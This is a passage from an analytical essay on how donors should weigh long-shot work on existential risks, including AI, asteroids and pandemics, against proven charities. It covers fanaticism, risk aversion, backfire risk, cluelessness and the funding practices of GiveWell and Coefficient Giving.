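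Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 with a related argument, one of two that Russell examines in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). People who reject fanaticism may be unsure how well life went for the inhabitants of the ancient Indus Valley. They might know that they would choose the safe option over the long shot whatever an archaeologist told them about the valley, yet their own principles can require them to choose the long shot while they remain ignorant. It seems absurd that they should need to consult the archaeologist when they already know what they would choose after hearing any answer. Fanatics avoid this problem because they choose the long shot whether or not they consult the archaeologist.

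Tarsney concludes that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. On his view, people may be unable to rank a long shot against a safe option, and may choose either.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can keep his wallet without giving up expected-value reasoning. Handing it to the mugger might bring him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss, but so might keeping it, because another visitor from the Seventh Dimension could be planning to reward him for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think one is more likely than the other, so the two possibilities cancel out, leaving only the certain loss of 10 livres if he hands over the wallet. One possibility seems more important only because the mugger mentioned it. His request is also evidence against his claim, since someone with such powers would have little need for a wallet.

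Small chances of doing good and harm don't always cancel out. Hiller and Hasan give the example of a driver whose emissions slightly raise the chance of harm. The emissions might also prevent some harm by accident, but that is less likely, so the driver should count the difference. Similarly, an asteroid survey might help prevent an impact, and nobody knows of an equally likely way for it to cause one. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of the tiny risks to future people do cancel out, though, so a donor has to consider each programme separately.

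### Long shots in an uncertain world

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) uses stochastic dominance to draw a different line between sensible gambles and muggings. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The heads ticket does better when the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket stochastically dominates it because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a greater chance of paying at least $2.

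Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational, and Tarsney proposes that people need no other rule. The rule seems far too weak, because it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But it forbids many more choices for people who care about the total value in the world and are very unsure what that total is.

Suppose the value of everything the donor can't affect is uncertain over a range of about a trillion lives, and no total in the middle of the range is much more likely than any other. Saving 20 lives through the charity then adds about 20 in a trillion to the chance that the world's total will pass any given mark. The programme's one-in-a-hundred-million chance of saving 8 billion lives adds about 80 in a trillion. If the probability of more extreme totals falls slowly enough, the programme adds more than the charity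 at every mark, so it dominates the charity and the donor has to choose it.

If a mugger promises to save 10<sup>30</sup> lives and has a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of keeping his word, the expected value of his offer is 10 billion lives. But accepting it can't raise the chance that the outcome exceeds any given threshold by more than 10<sup>-20</sup>, which is far less than 20 in a trillion. Accepting the offer doesn't dominate giving to the charity, so the donor may refuse.

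The rule therefore supports the donor's long shot and makes the mugger's optional, without setting a threshold. The result depends on how uncertain the background is. If the range were only a million lives, the charity would raise the chance of passing a mark in the middle by about 20 in a million. That is more than the programme's entire chance of success, so the donor could choose either.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

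In expected-value reasoning, saving 50 lives for certain is as good as a 50% chance of saving 100. Many people would prefer to save the 50 for certain. This preference can count in favor of work on existential risk if it comes from a dislike of bad results for the world, or against it if it comes from a dislike of having achieved nothing.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of the first kind. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value is:

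worse outcome + *R*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *R*(*p*) is the weight it gets. If *R*(*p*) is just *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use *p*<sup>2</sup>. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At the first, he is certain to see 49 new species. At the second, he has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has an expected value of 50 species, but a weight of *p*<sup>2</sup> reduces its value to 25.

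The same caution can count against preventing extinction if survival might lead to something worse. If extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 60% chance of a wonderful future worth 100 and a 40% chance of a miserable one worth −100, the expected value of survival is 20. With a weight of *p*<sup>2</sup> on the chance of the better future, the value of survival falls to −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, so the cautious person would prefer extinction.

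Pettigrew's own example is less pessimistic. It assumes that a long happy future is a thousand times as likely as a long miserable one, and that money spent on securing humanity's future adds three times as much to the chance of the happy future as to the chance of the miserable one. Expected value favours spending the money. But the argument implies that people cautious enough to prefer a guaranteed 35 species to a 50% chance of 100 should instead fund a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew calls this conclusion troubling and looks for ways to resist it.

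The result depends heavily on the possibility of a future as bad as the best one is good. If only people alive today count and the catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen, caution has the opposite effect. With a 10% risk and a weight of *p*<sup>2</sup>, the donor's cut of one in a hundred million in that risk is worth about 144 lives instead of 80, while the charity's 20 lives are still worth 20. Buchak has used her theory to argue that money should go to averting extinction before improving the health of people alive now.

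People who want to avoid making no difference reach the opposite conclusion from people who want to avoid bad outcomes for the world. *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second option saves 10 lives in expectation, but if a donor values each result by the square root of the number of lives they personally save, the first is worth 1 and the second about 0.3. By that measure, saving 20 lives through the charity is worth 5,000 times as much as the donor's chance of saving 8 billion.

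Hilary Greaves and her co-authors showed that this attitude can conflict with wanting the world to go well. It can lead people to choose stochastically dominated options, and a group who share it can bring about a result that every one of them thinks is worse. This happens if the million donors all choose the charity because each wants to be sure of having helped. Tarsney likewise thinks people should care about how things turn out rather than how much of the improvement is theirs. But some donors do care about their own part, and some funders use models that allow for this.

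Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people should maximise expected value, because over a long series of choices they would prefer that policy. This is persuasive for the birdwatcher, who can expect good and bad trips to even out, but less so for gifts to the programme, because even a million of them have only a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe.

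### What if the expected value is undefined?

All these comparisons assume that each option has an expected value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that this may be false for anyone who counts all future lives equally and adds up their value.

The problem arises when the possible gains and the possible losses both add up to infinity, even though every outcome is finite. In a bet called the Pasadena game, the outcomes multiplied by their probabilities are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they come to about 0.69. Adding the same terms with two gains for every loss gives about 1.04. Other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

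Wilkinson describes a speculative model in which civilisation spreads to many places, which the expansion of the universe eventually separates so widely that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out. Extremely large futures then remain likely enough that their value, weighted by probability, adds up to infinity. Some of these futures are good and some are miserable, so the sum includes both positive and negative infinity.

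Anyone who gives this model even a very small probability also gets an undefined expected value for the future overall, since adding a finite number to an undefined one doesn't make it defined. Plain expected-value reasoning can then no longer show that ignoring an existential risk is costly. But this doesn't favour inaction, because the same reasoning also can't show that funding the programme is wasteful, or even that saving a child is better than doing nothing.

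One solution is to give less and less weight to extra value as outcomes become extremely good or bad. That makes the sum finite, but it gives up the risk neutrality of ordinary expected-value reasoning. Another solution keeps risk neutrality but adds up the outcomes in a set order, starting from the middle of the range and moving towards both ends at the same speed. Under this rule, saving a child is better than doing nothing. Reducing extinction risk is also better than doing nothing if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, but worse if it is more likely to be bad.

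Wilkinson points out a surprising consequence of the second solution. If the far future is more likely to be good, even the slightest increase in humanity's chance of reaching it is worth more than saving any finite number of people today. Neglecting such an increase would then lose more than any finite good could make up for, which is fanaticism again. Wilkinson treats this result as only suggestive, because the true range of possible futures may be too complicated even for the extended rule.

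A donor who counts only people alive today doesn't have this problem, because the number of lives at stake is limited.

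## What does it cost to act on the wrong risk, or to act badly?

Anyone who counts the losses from inaction also has to count the losses from action. Money spent on one risk isn't available for anything else. A programme can also make the danger worse, and one that slows down a technology delays whatever good the technology would have done.

### What $100 million would have bought

The charity in the running example saves a life for every $5,000, which is realistic. GiveWell's (2021) average costs for its top charities, last updated in November 2025, range from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. At those prices, $100 million saves about 18,000 to 29,000 lives.

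GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell estimates that it adds only 46 million, because another funder would have bought some nets anyway. The estimate is rough, and the middle half of GiveWell's range for the grant's cost-effectiveness spans nearly a factor of four.

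These charities could also use more money. GiveWell expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026, and aims to spend at least $2.5 billion on malaria between 2027 and 2032.

The next table compares the nets with some of the earlier estimates for catastrophic risks, counting only people alive now.

| Use of $100 million | Cost per expected life | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets in the Congo | $4,100 | 24,000 |
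| Shulman and Thornley's programme, if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $16,000 | 6,250 |
| The same programme, if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $80,000 | 1,250 |
| Harris's further asteroid surveys, if they stay useful for a century | $320,000 | 310 |

The figures for Shulman and Thornley's programme are averages over $400 billion of spending, and the best $100 million of it might do far better than the average. To match the nets, $100 million would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 330,000.

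That may be too strict a test. If GiveWell lost $100 million, it would presumably still buy the nets and drop its least cost-effective grants instead. It judged the Congo grant to be 16 times as good as its benchmark, and would fund anything above 6 times. So the loss might be closer to 9,000 lives, or other benefits of the same value. The programme would then have to lower the chance of everyone dying by only about 1 in 900,000.

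The loss also depends on who is spending the money. If a government cuts its budget for asteroid surveys, it probably won't spend the savings on preventing malaria in the Congo. Someone who criticises a government for funding surveys while children die of malaria is comparing the surveys with an option that officials may never have considered.

The rival use of the money may be preventing another catastrophe. Take Ord's estimates for this century of 10% for AI and 5% for nuclear war, and suppose that AI would kill all 8 billion people and the war would kill 5 billion. The expected tolls are 800 million and 250 million. If $100 million would remove the same fraction of either risk, the donor should spend it on AI. But if it would remove more than 3.2 times as large a fraction of the nuclear risk, spending it on AI is a misallocation. This is quite possible when one field has plenty of money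 and the other has lost most of its funders, since the cheapest useful work in the poorer field may still be unfunded.

### A rule that allows for harm

The break-even rule assumed that a programme either helps or does nothing. Suppose instead that it has a probability *q* of backfiring. If it works, it cuts the risk by a fraction *r*, as before, and if it backfires, it raises the risk by a fraction *h*. The programme's advantage over the best alternative is then:

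*p* × *L* × [(1 − *q*) × *r* − *q* × *h*] − *B*

With the example's numbers, the programme saves 8,000 expected lives if it can't backfire, and the charity saves 2,000. The table shows how the 8,000 changes when the programme can backfire.

| Chance of backfiring | Harm as large as the benefit | Harm 3 times as large | Harm 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% | 7,200 | 6,400 | 3,600 |
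| 10% | 6,400 | 4,800 | −800 |
| 20% | 4,800 | 1,600 | −9,600 |
| 40% | 1,600 | −4,800 | −27,200 |

The charity becomes the better choice once the chance of backfiring passes 37.5% if the harm is as large as the benefit, 18.75% if it is 3 times as large, and 6.8% if it is 10 times as large. (Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would set these limits lower.)

Long shots are much more vulnerable to a small chance of harm. Suppose the 8,000 lives come from a 10% chance of saving 80,000, and the programme otherwise does nothing. Adding a 7.5% chance of an equally large harm lowers the expected number of lives saved from 8,000 to 2,000, the same as the charity. A 10% chance of harm lowers it to zero. A donor who accepts a small chance of success therefore can't dismiss a small chance of harm as unlikely, because the two chances may be about the same size.

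### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one believed to have caused the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October and reached about 45 million people within ten weeks, but the virus never spread beyond the base.

The government stopped the campaign in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies found roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died.

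These deaths don't show that the plan was a mistake in March. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review for the US government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Suppose the chance was 2%, a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, and the campaign would have prevented half of those deaths. The campaign would then have saved 1,000 lives in expectation, far more than 30.

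By October the case was much weaker, because nobody had found an outbreak anywhere else. On the same assumptions, the campaign would have killed more people than it saved if the chance of a pandemic had fallen below 0.06%. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for treating the making and use of the vaccine as one decision, and for not planning when to reconsider. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had favoured storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but others feared that flu would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That worry was reasonable, but the decision table should have included stockpiling as a separate option.

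### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

With swine flu, people could at least count the harm afterwards. The effects of a grant to an AI company are much harder to trace.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, $30 million over three years. It justified the grant mainly by the partnership that came with the money (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was "willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

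Open Philanthropy's published reasons didn't include an estimate of the chance that the grant would speed up dangerous technology. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties gave outsiders a reason to want an independent estimate of the possible harm, though they don't show that the decision was wrong.

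Some people objected at the time, including Hoffman, who suspected in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI's work had little to do with controlling superintelligence and would draw money and attention away from groups studying that problem.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and competition between AI companies became much more intense. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force overall "highly debatable". He guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks, and said that much of the point of the grant to OpenAI was to take part in its early decisions.

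The money and the board seat need separate assessments. OpenAI already existed and had other large donors, so without the $30 million it would probably have raised money sooner or spent less for a while. We therefore can't attribute everything OpenAI did later, good or bad, to the grant.

The board seat might have mattered more. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. So the influence didn't last, though it may have changed earlier decisions that outsiders can't see.

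The example's charity would have saved about 6,000 lives with $30 million. Nobody has shown whether the grant did more good than that, or even whether it did more good than harm.

### Safety research that adds to the danger

Research meant to make a technology safer can also make it more powerful. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. They hoped it would help people control AI. Versions of it later helped turn erratic language models into useful products such as ChatGPT, which brought the industry more money and competition.

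Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still been worthwhile, because without it people would have underestimated what AI could do for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. This is plausible, but nobody can check it, because it compares the actual world with one in which the research never happened.

Speeding up AI development even slightly can cancel a small safety benefit. Suppose safety work everywhere lowers the risk from AI by a tenth each year until transformative AI arrives. An earlier arrival leaves less time for that work, so a research project that lowers the risk by one part in 10,000 does more harm than good if it also brings the arrival forward by more than about eight hours.

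Biologists have had a similar argument. In 2011 two teams made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, partly to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths, because the virus might escape. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, replied that an escape would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The chance of a mistake in Fouchier's reasoning is much higher than that, so Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning applies to his estimate. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is too wide for anyone to work out from it how much the research would have to achieve to be worthwhile.

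### The price of waiting

The eight-hour calculation treats the early arrival of AI as purely bad. But if AI goes well, an earlier arrival also brings its benefits sooner, including to some people who would otherwise have died too early to receive them.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a constant risk of killing everyone. People should carry on for as long as:

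value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 10, and people should use AI. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and they should stop immediately.

At a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should keep using AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on η, the number from Weitzman's theorem. When η is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When η is 2, extra money loses its value faster as people get richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction.

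Jones also calculates the largest one-off extinction risk that people should accept. The table compares AI that only makes them richer with AI that also halves the death rate.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

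If η is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth isn't worth much risk, because people soon get nearly all the benefit that money can bring. Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on whether AI would cure diseases, and much less on the growth rate.

These limits apply when the only choices are to use AI now or never. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until the risk has fallen as far as it can. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) added pauses to the model. An August 2025 correction reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

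*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) studies waiting in more detail. Bostrom's maxipok rule gave enormous weight to future generations, but here he deliberately considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a safe superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would add only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research is making progress, it may be better to wait, as the next table from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows.

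| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its size | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% of its size | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% of its size | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Each year of waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die before the launch. In the second row, people should wait until the risk is down to about 19%. At that level, another year of waiting would lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points. It would also lower the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 2 points, because Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year and the launch has about an 80% chance of success.

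A death rate of 2.5% is too high for the near future. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the current 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. At that rate, the same calculation implies waiting until the risk is about 6%. The rate would climb as today's population aged, so the right figure is probably in between. Either way, the wait is longer than in Bostrom's table.

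Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. People would also disagree about how long the pause should last, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

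Including future generations changes the answer. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live later, a year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 6 in a billion. Bostrom says the paper leaves such considerations out and that a full judgement would need them.

When estimating the value of a campaign to restrict AI, a donor should therefore subtract the benefits the campaign would delay, weighted by the chance that AI would have delivered them. This doesn't apply to safety research that doesn't slow anything down.

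### The precautionary principle

Many people would rather follow a simpler rule and be careful when in doubt. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, but stronger versions of this "precautionary principle" would forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

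The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids every option. It rules out nuclear power, since a reactor might melt down. It also rules out giving up nuclear power if countries would burn more coal instead, since the smoke would kill people. Similarly, it rules out both building superintelligence, which might kill everyone, and banning it, which might leave billions to die of diseases it could have cured.

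Sunstein thought the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that are vivid or new, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. Omission bias also makes the dangers of inaction easier to ignore.

Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle, under which governments should give special attention to risks whose worst outcomes are catastrophic, even if nobody can estimate the probabilities well. They should take the full expected loss seriously, including the indirect damage that follows a disaster, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. Sometimes they may go further and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Sunstein still wanted governments to consider what precautions cost and whether they create new dangers.

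Maximin needs limits, because on its own it would justify giving up almost anything to avoid the most far-fetched disaster. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested using it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they give up, face an unacceptable outcome otherwise, and consider only realistic threats.

Asteroid surveys fit these conditions fairly well, since at worst a survey wastes some tens of millions of dollars. A ban on superintelligence fits them less easily. People would give up a great deal, and the worst outcome may be extinction with or without the ban, if a superintelligence could have stopped some other catastrophe. In that case maximin can't rank the options, and one still has to estimate the probabilities.

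### When nobody knows whether the effect is good or bad

Sometimes people can't tell whether a programme's long-run effects will be good or bad overall. Almost anything we do will change the distant future. Driving to the shops delays other drivers by a few seconds, which affects when some of them conceive children, and so which people exist for centuries afterwards. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their total consequences, because the visible consequences are a tiny part of the total.

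Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that such cases are usually harmless. The driver has no more reason to think that the trip will lead to a tyrant's birth than that staying at home will, so the two possibilities cancel, much as Pascal's many muggers do. Greaves worried more about what she called complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

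Malaria nets, for example, save children's lives. This may make a population larger, or parents may have fewer children once they expect them all to survive. A larger or richer population might invent cures or use up resources. The effects of work on existential risk are also hard to predict, as the argument over the OpenAI grant shows.

Suppose the donor thinks that the programme's long-run effects, compared with the charity's, could be worth anything from a loss of a million lives to a gain of a million, and has no grounds for choosing one figure in that range. On the known effects, the programme is ahead by 6,000 lives, so its total advantage is anywhere from −994,000 to +1,006,000 lives. Under a rule called maximality, a choice is wrong only if some other option is better on every reasonable estimate. Neither option here is better than the other on every estimate, so the donor may choose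 either.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that someone who cares about all long-run effects and accepts maximality may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children.

On this view, the cost of neglecting the programme is unknown rather than zero, so the donor can't say whether neglecting it is a mistake. If the programme and the charity were exactly equal, saving one more life would make the charity better. In this case, even a thousand more lives wouldn't settle which is better.

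One reply is that the donor should make a best guess. If the donor guesses that the unknown effects average out to zero, the programme is again ahead by 6,000. But if the donor guessed a loss of 10,000 lives, the charity would be ahead, and the two guesses differ by only half of one percent of the range. A donor may have to guess in order to act, but shouldn't have much confidence in a choice that depends on so small a difference.

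Another reply is to count only the effects that people can foresee. Greaves rejected this in a 2020 lecture, because a donor who cares about the total has no reason to think that the ignored effects are small or cancel out. She was more drawn to looking for programmes whose long-run effects are easier to predict, and thought that reducing the risk of extinction might be one of them. If humanity dies out, that effect won't fade or reverse.

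The case for funding work on existential risk is stronger for some programmes than for others. It is fairly clear how a survey that finds a dangerous asteroid could help prevent an impact, although people could misuse the technology for deflecting asteroids. It is much less clear how a grant to an AI company would reduce the risk. The case also requires a donor to believe that humanity's future will be good on the whole, which Pettigrew's cautious reasoners might not accept.

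One can also deny that everything depends on the total consequences. Nearly everyone thinks that the passer-by in Singer's example must pull the child out of the pond, although nobody knows what the child's descendants will do. Lenman concluded that such duties can't come from the total consequences. If the child's need is a sufficient reason, people can have a duty to help without knowing how the next thousand years will go. This supports the case for the charity more than the case for the programme, since the charity's beneficiaries have stronger individual claims, but everyone alive has at least a small claim to protection from a catastrophe.

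Donors also have to apply the doubt evenly. Someone who rejects the programme because its long-run effects are unknown, then gives to the charity because it saves 2,000 lives, has ignored the charity's long-run effects. Leaving the money in the bank also has unknown long-run effects.

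## How do donors and funders weigh the two errors?

Funders have to spend their money despite these doubts, and some have published how they choose. They can miss a large risk that they could have reduced, or waste money on a risk that was small or that they couldn't affect. A funder that demands stronger evidence will waste less money but miss more of the large risks it could have reduced.

### Hits-based giving

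Open Philanthropy, which made the OpenAI grant, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy announced it would support projects that were more than 90% likely to fail, as long as their expected value was high enough. It called this "hits-based" giving and compared it to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, treats a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as just as promising as preventing 500 for certain.

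Coefficient Giving supports the policy with examples from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded the research that led to the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment wouldn't support it. One such success can make up for a great many failures. But people remember the bets that succeeded, and a fair test of the method would also count the donors who made similar bets and got nothing. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2016 that its examples might mislead for this reason.

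A funder who makes many long-shot grants can be fairly sure that at least one will succeed. If 20 independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 12%. With 50 grants, it is about 0.5%. Funders trying to prevent extinction don't have this reassurance. If a thousand grants each had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it, the chance that any of them would succeed is only about 0.1%, and nobody could tell afterwards whether one had.

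Funders can see whether a field grows. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a summer programme in AI safety that some Stanford students were running on the side. The programme began with five fellows and now trains several groups of about 100 a year. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant clearly succeeded in training people, but that doesn't show how much those people have lowered the risk, which is what determines *r* in the break-even rule.

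Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique that might wipe out malaria mosquitoes, have advanced the science but haven't yet saved any lives. After Covid-19, it funded campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but most of the public money they sought never came.

Its staff try to limit waste by asking how important a problem is, how much others neglect it and whether anyone can make progress on it. They write down forecasts of each grant's success and check them later. They also consider how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, and look for projects whose worst plausible case is acceptable. This is a rough substitute for estimating *q*, the chance of a backfire, and *h*, its size.

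The policy has become a little more cautious since 2016. Coefficient Giving now suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts that uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer a safer grant. This is close to Karnofsky's old argument for shrinking impressive estimates. In the 2016 version, Open Philanthropy wrote more about safeguards it wouldn't insist on, including strong evidence, expert agreement and a strict distance from friends who might want grants. It argued that excluding friends would mean losing some of the best ideas. Considering friends for grants makes a funder less likely to miss a hit but more likely to fund a friend's bad idea.

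Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. It has cut the most steps for grants that are clearly good enough. That makes sense, because a longer investigation probably wouldn't change those decisions, transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and staff time is the main limit on what it can do.

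### Worldview diversification

A funder who accepts long shots still has to decide how much to spend on AI and how much on malaria. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains that the organization divides its money among four "worldviews", each a set of assumptions about what matters and how the world changes. The four focus on measurable gains in health and income, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific progress, and animal welfare.

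Coefficient Giving itself sets out the case against spreading money across worldviews. Investors diversify because they could go bankrupt. Philanthropists can't go bankrupt, so if they knew which worldview had the best opportunities, they should put all their money there.

Coefficient Giving holds that different worldviews may have no common scale. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters even slightly may conclude that work on factory farming does far more good than health programmes, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter will find the same work worthless, and more data wouldn't settle their disagreement. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its money among worldviews according to how credible each one seems, without multiplying that credibility by how much would be at stake if the worldview were true.

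Dividing money by credibility blocks Chappell's argument about high stakes, because a model with 1% credibility would get a small share, however large its stakes were. But anyone who thinks the stakes are comparable will see the rest of the money as misallocated. Coefficient Giving accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

The policy doesn't require equal shares, as Coefficient Giving pointed out when it adopted the approach in 2016. It also suits large funders better than small ones. A donor with a few thousand dollars can reasonably pick one area.

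### What GiveWell leaves out

GiveWell is much stricter about evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a $6.3 million grant that GiveWell recommended to give infants in Burkina Faso the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year. In a large randomised trial, mass treatment with the drug had reduced child deaths by about 14%. Because chance decided who got the drug, researchers could tell what would have happened without it.

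Nobody can run such a trial on a programme to prevent human extinction, so a donor who insists on this kind of evidence will never fund such a programme, even if it would have done more good than anything else. The same donor would have turned down McCormick's research, since nobody could test the pill before inventing it. Open Philanthropy added in 2016 that good evidence usually takes years of well-funded work, so by the time an idea has it, other funders have probably found it too.

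In return, GiveWell's donors waste less and find out sooner when something isn't working. The leaders of Coefficient Giving disagree about how much extra weight to give this. Berger sees GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly valuable form of diversification. Otis Reid, who oversees the global health work, thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already includes the advantage, in which case adding a bonus for good evidence would count it twice.

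### The first million and the thousandth

Both funders try to judge what the next dollar would do, which can differ greatly from what the average dollar does. Suppose the first $1 million spent on a neglected risk saves 10,000 lives in expectation, the second saves 5,000, and the *n*th saves 10,000/*n*. The charity in the example saves 200 lives per million. Each of the first 49 millions then saves more lives if spent on the risk, the 50th saves the same number either way, and the thousandth saves only 10 if spent on the risk.

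| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| All of it on the risk | 75,000 |
| All of it on the charity | 200,000 |
| $50 million on the risk, the rest on the charity | 235,000 |

Someone would conclude that the risk deserved none of the money if they looked only at the first two rows, and all of it if they looked only at the first million.

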